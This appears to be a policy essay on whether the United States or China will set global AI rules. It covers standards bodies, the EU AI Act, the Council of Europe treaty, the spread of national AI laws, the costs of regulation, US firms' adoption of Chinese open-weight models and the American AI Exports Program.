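Trade law gives ISO and ITU standards extra force. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A specification that a few companies drafted can therefore become part of a country's law years later, even if that country took no part in the work.

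Standards bodies may be China's best opportunity to write the rules for AI, as American politicians fear, but there is little evidence that it has succeeded. CSIS says China has invested heavily in standards work in recent years, "albeit with mixed results." The United States can also still win in these organizations when it tries. In January 2023, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, succeeded Houlin Zhao of China, who had led the ITU for eight years.

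### Laws that bind

The EU's AI Act is the clearest counterexample to the claim that only the United States or China can write AI rules for others. The European Commission proposed it, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so American developers must comply with it to sell there.

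The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

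A defender of the rule-setting argument could fairly object that this is only regional law, and the EU is also reconsidering parts of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. But Congress has passed nothing comparable, so apart from US state laws, the most detailed binding obligations on America's leading AI companies currently come from Europe.

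Europe also hosted the negotiations for the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that the signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States. The treaty requires governments to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each country can apply the treaty's obligations directly or pursue the same goals in its own way. The treaty exempts national security activities.

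The United States helped negotiate this treaty, and China took no part. Journalists reported during the talks that the American side wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies, and the flexible clause on companies looks like a compromise with that position. The United States therefore shaped an AI rule by taking part in the negotiations. It may get little lasting benefit, because a signature doesn't bind a country until it ratifies. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU take that final step (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025).

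Georgia signed this treaty in 2024 and joined WAICO in 2026. Brunei and Vietnam joined WAICO on the same day and also belong to the trade agreement that succeeded the TPP. These governments don't seem to think they have to choose one side's rules.

### The American turn

The United States hasn't always been hostile to international AI bodies. During President Trump's first term, it endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments. In 2020 Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented American membership as a way to counter China. The Biden administration went further by backing the 2024 UN resolution and the Council of Europe treaty.

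Kratsios returned to the White House in 2025 as director of its science office and took the opposite position. He told the UN Security Council that September that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, as Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reported. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he dropped the qualification about centralized control and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." But that same week the United States joined China and more than 80 other countries in endorsing the summit's voluntary declaration.

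By June the State Department was leaving some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance." But he said officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

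The administration gives two main reasons for its opposition. The first is that international bodies burden innovation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He complained that the UN's Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear." The second is that adversaries can shape what these bodies produce. The 2025 AI Action Plan cites the Chinese companies' work on facial recognition standards as an example.

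This second reason is in tension with the administration's view that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards anyway. If that view is right, what Chinese delegates achieve in Geneva shouldn't matter much, and if it does matter, American absence makes their work easier. The administration's best answer is probably that a UN body can do harm even if it can't do much good, and that staying away deprives it of authority. Doubts at CSIS about the Dialogue's relevance somewhat support that answer. It works less well for ISO, where the other members can keep voting and the standards will exist whether or not Americans help write them.

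Kratsios also told his audience in New Delhi that America wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards." He said AI governance had to be local, and offered financing help and technical volunteers to countries that buy American systems. Schumer, by contrast, had hoped the world would follow an American law. On sovereignty and development aid, Kratsios's message is close to what China tells the same governments.

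### Is China gaining ground?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China has gained diplomatic influence in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods while AI norms and standards are still taking shape.

They are more specific than most politicians about how this could hurt the United States. Chinese rules specify what data developers may use for training, what a model may say, and how a company must register a service before offering it. If other countries adopted similar ones, Chinese companies would already comply, while American companies would face new costs and awkward political choices. One Chinese safety benchmark, from a think tank under the industry ministry, has a category for "sensitive politics" that includes territorial sovereignty and major national policies. If an American company's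 model had to pass such a test abroad, the company would be under pressure to censor it.

This is a good reason to care who writes the rules, but weaker evidence that China is writing them, because China can gain diplomatic goodwill without getting other countries to adopt a benchmark. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive," though they think it would still earn diplomatic rewards. WAICO's founding two months after they published strengthens their case somewhat, because China can now regularly gather governments in an organization it started and hosts.

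The evidence up to late 2026 still supports the skeptics. China's three initiatives are statements of its own policy, the UN texts are recommendations, and WAICO has promised to impose little on its members. The laws with real penalties are national or European. The first premise of the rule-setting argument, that somebody will soon write rules for the whole world, also looks doubtful. Governments have been adding overlapping organizations and agreements, none of which has the authority to replace the others.

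Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in international bodies and shape what they produce, instead of treating every such body as a threat to its sovereignty. Neither the pro-regulation nor the anti-regulation version of the argument includes this recommendation, and American diplomats could follow it whether Congress passes a strict AI law or none at all.

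## Does regulating AI at home strengthen or weaken American influence abroad?

Both versions of the rule-setting argument assume that American policy at home has a large effect abroad. Supporters of regulation rely on AI laws spreading to other countries, and opponents rely on regulation causing a country to lose its technological lead. Both happen, but less reliably than either side assumes. Governments have mostly copied parts of foreign AI laws rather than whole laws, and the cost of regulation depends heavily on which companies it covers.

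### Do AI laws spread?

The best-known way for laws to spread is the Brussels effect, in which companies and governments outside the European Union voluntarily adopt its rules. A foreign company must meet European rules to sell in Europe, and if a separate European version would cost too much, it sells the same version everywhere. Having paid to comply, it may then ask its own government to impose similar rules on its competitors. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the term too loosely. For instance, they often apply it to EU laws that directly bind foreign companies, which must obey them.

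In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) named the effect and set out the conditions for it. A government needs a market too valuable for foreign companies to leave, and officials who can enforce its rules. It must also want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere else too. The rules have to protect people who won't move away, such as consumers, rather than investors, who can take their money to a country with looser rules. Finally, companies must find it too difficult or expensive to vary the product by market. Bradford thought that only the EU then had this influence across many areas of law.

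The United States easily meets the conditions on market size and consumers. It has technical expertise, since government scientists already test advanced models, but no federal agency has general power to enforce AI rules. The country mainly lacks the will to pass strict rules. California, whose economy is larger than those of all but a few countries, has shown more willingness. In 2025 it required the developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans.

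Whether companies can vary their product by country depends on the rule. A developer can cheaply make a chatbot refuse certain requests in one country, or keep a product out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU. Training a separate model for each country would cost far more, so rules about training data or testing before release tend to affect the model that everyone gets. Congress has an extra advantage because most of the leading developers are American, so it can regulate how they build their models. A federal testing law would affect the American models that people use in Kenya without any action by Kenya's government, but it would have little effect on the Chinese models they use.

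Early evidence on whether companies follow the EU's AI Act voluntarily is mixed. Nearly half of the companies that cite it in their governance disclosures are not legally required to follow it, according to research described by Hajdari (2026) in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. But a company can cite a law without changing what it does, and The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* argues that the real test is whether affected people can challenge harmful outcomes. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only faint traces of the Act in the privacy documents of language-model companies. Only Mistral, which is French, mentioned it explicitly, though the same companies still used the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law. The comparison is a little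 unfair, because privacy policies are where one would expect to find the GDPR, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were only a few months old.

The GDPR gave other governments a reason to copy it that the AI Act doesn't. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, other countries wanted to meet Europe's privacy standards so that data could flow freely. The European Commission can formally recognize a country's privacy protections as adequate, which makes it easier for companies there to receive Europeans' data. Some governments copied European privacy law because they lacked the staff to write their own, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). The paper's example is a right to be forgotten in the Philippines' 2012 privacy act, which is older than the GDPR and so must have drawn on earlier European rules or drafts.

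#### AI laws since 2024

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, shows how governments mix elements of foreign AI rules. Like the EU's law, it puts extra duties on AI that companies use for decisions such as hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses of AI, and the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

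South Korea may have taken a threshold in its AI rules from an American rule that lasted less than fifteen months. Korea's safety duties for the most powerful models begin at 10²⁶ calculations during training. President Biden used the same figure in his 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, as Chun and colleagues note.

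Other countries have taken different approaches. Japan's law of May 2025 promotes AI and has no penalties. Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) reported that Vietnam's law took effect on March 1, 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's does, but Vietnam joined China's organization, WAICO, a few months later. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identified Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to the European model. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry had succeeded in weakening some of the provisions on high-risk systems.

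China ordered labels for synthetic media in 2022, before the EU or South Korea, and so has a claim to being first. That doesn't show that anyone copied it, because labeling is an obvious response to fake videos. Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide*, compared AI laws in the places that have introduced the most of them, including the EU, China, the United States, Britain, Brazil and Russia, and found that their approaches differ significantly. Even where laws are similar, researchers would need to know which foreign texts the drafters consulted to show that one law influenced another.

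Europe's experience is a warning to supporters of American regulation. The EU has about 450 million consumers and passed its AI Act early, but few countries have copied it closely. A modest US federal law might do better, because the AI Act is long and needs many trained officials to run it. But supporters of a federal law should expect other countries to take a definition or a threshold from it and leave out the parts that don't suit them.

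### Does regulation cost a country its lead?

China's record suggests that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes three sets of Chinese rules that were among the first of their kind in the world.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022. They grew out of the Communist Party's anger in 2017 that news apps from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, let software rather than editors choose what people read. Companies must now adjust lists of trending topics by hand to reflect the government's priorities, but users can also turn recommendations off. After journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers, officials added protections for those workers. The rules also created a registry where developers of influential algorithms file information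 about their training data and assess their own security.

China finished its rules on synthetic media on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Besides labels, they require users to register with their real names. The third set, on generative AI, followed in 2023. A draft would have required training data and answers to be "true and accurate," which no chatbot could guarantee, and officials softened that requirement in the final version. Since September 2025, companies have had to put hidden markers in AI-generated files in addition to visible labels.

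These rules delayed Chinese companies. Baidu held back its chatbot, Ernie, for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment. The process later got easier, and 346 generative AI services had registered by March 2025, according to figures Abiri collected. Chinese companies narrowed the American lead during the same period. So a country can regulate AI products, even with heavy censorship, and still compete.

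Some American rules could still do harm. China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test models without approval. A rule that made American developers wait for permission before training or release might delay them more. Much of the Chinese effort also goes into controlling political speech, so it is weak evidence of how much safety testing would burden developers.

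#### How long is the American lead?

In June 2023, the month of Schumer's speech, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the best-known argument that America could regulate AI without losing its lead. Chinese language models were well behind, they wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, and their developers relied on foreign research while facing chip controls from Washington and censorship at home. That view was reasonable at the time, but it depended on a large American lead.

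Abiri reaches the same conclusion from nearly the opposite fact. He argues that deregulating to win the race makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

1. A burst of speed produces a durable lead.
2. Regulation slows developers enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of moving fast with few safeguards.

His main evidence against the first is the drop in the American lead from nine percent to two between January 2024 and February 2025. Those figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. The MMLU scores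 probably exaggerate how far China caught up, because the best models were nearing the maximum score and had little room left to pull ahead.

Time is a better measure for this purpose. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees said the usual assumption of a six-month lag no longer held in areas such as cybersecurity. Their example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Five months is close to six, and the bigger change is that Zhipu published its model's weights, so anyone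 can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Abiri is right that no single breakthrough gives the United States a lasting advantage. But China's average lag of seven months over about three years means that American companies kept making new breakthroughs, and in that sense their lead has lasted. A short lead can strengthen the case against regulation, since a delay like Baidu's would use up most of it. The strength of that case therefore depends heavily on Abiri's second assumption, about how much regulation slows developers.

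#### What does regulation cost?

Abiri's evidence on costs comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the average authorization time by 40 percent with a sandbox, a program that lets companies test new products under supervision. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress passed a series of reforms, starting in 1992 with a law that let the regulator charge companies fees.

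These examples support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Faster drug reviews show that better funding reduces the delay a regulator causes, but companies might have moved faster still without a review. The British sandbox is closer to Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act than to a new set of safety duties.

Cruz makes the simplest opposing argument by pointing to Europe. He said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Europe does have far fewer leading AI companies than the United States, but Bradford, whose later work Abiri uses, attributes this mostly to other factors, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. That makes it hard to blame privacy or AI law for the whole gap, which is also much older than the AI Act.

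Still, there is good evidence that European rules hurt small companies. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Compliance has fixed costs, so a start-up with ten employees may need almost as many documents as a company with ten thousand. Abiri concedes that something similar happened after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, when 90 percent of small American banks reported higher compliance costs. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that when developing countries adopt EU-style digital rules, the costs make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. European officials have partly accepted the criticism. The Commission's proposals of late 2025 would make it easier to train general-purpose models on personal data,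 according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025).

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, as Trahan and Obernolte's draft does. The large developers it covers can afford to publish a safety plan. The objection is stronger against laws that cover every business using AI to make decisions about people.

Conflicting state laws are a separate problem, and a more serious one for large developers. A company that sells nationwide may face different definitions, deadlines and reporting duties in each state. But states copy one another. When New York adopted a law on advanced models in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's. Supporters of regulation expect foreign governments to copy American rules in the same way, although New York and California have much more in common than the United States and Indonesia.

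*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons to doubt Abiri's third assumption, which is about security: a race could end with the United States being overtaken, with a war, or with people losing control of AI systems. War could start because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side could believe it was stronger. These dangers would matter less if a race were already unavoidable, but the paper questions whether China has joined one, as do Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. A defender of speed could reply that America can't know what China will do next, but that is a stronger reason to keep a lead than to give up testing the models that provide it.

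### Can products set the rules?

The AI Action Plan claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. If that is right, sales matter more than law, and Washington should worry most about whose models people use. Many people, including Americans, now use Chinese models.

The House chairmen, both Republicans, reported in November 2026 that American companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and its assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither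 Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. CDO Magazine notes that private companies can legally use these models, although some federal agencies restrict them.

Chinese models are popular elsewhere too. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, concludes that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI. By then, developers had built more than 100,000 models based on the Chinese Qwen family. The chief executive of the German company Siemens said he saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open-source AI to train its specialized industrial models (The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*).

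Sheehan predicted in 2023 that Chinese rules would spread as the default settings of Chinese exports, and gave content controls on language models in Indonesia as an example. But some companies change the defaults. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Most businesses won't do this, and the House chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A company that uses a model to sort refund requests, though, may never see how the model answers questions about Taiwan.

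Licenses give developers more direct control. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, the chairmen found, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen expect cheap models to become expensive once companies depend on them. They compare this dependence to American carriers' reliance on Huawei telecommunications equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei's customers couldn't copy its equipment, whereas Airbnb can keep using the models it already has, though it would lose access to newer ones if they were restricted.

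All this happened while the United States had no comprehensive AI law, so light federal regulation was not enough to keep American companies using American models. This doesn't show that regulation would have kept them, or that it would have done no harm. The chairmen's main explanation has little to do with regulation. They say American developers don't offer a competitive open-weight model at the price customers want, and that Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities.

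Some of the proposed remedies are themselves rules. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

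#### The AI Exports Program

The Trump administration is also trying to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries (Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). Groups of companies offer foreign governments everything they would need, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. An official at the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values."

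The Trump administration's AI exports program started slowly, with delays and some confusion (Axios, *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase*, 2026). By July 2026 it had received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion*, 2026), and in November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, including one led by Salesforce. American diplomats will show foreign buyers a menu of the groups' packages. Chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The "SI" in the program's new name stands for "Super Intelligence," the administration's term for AI.

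Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Even a new sale doesn't give Washington a say in the buyer's laws. Europeans have relied on American software for decades, and they still passed the GDPR and the AI Act, largely with American companies in mind. The Commerce Department could get more influence by making financing conditional on the buyer's adopting particular technical standards, but it would first have to choose those standards.
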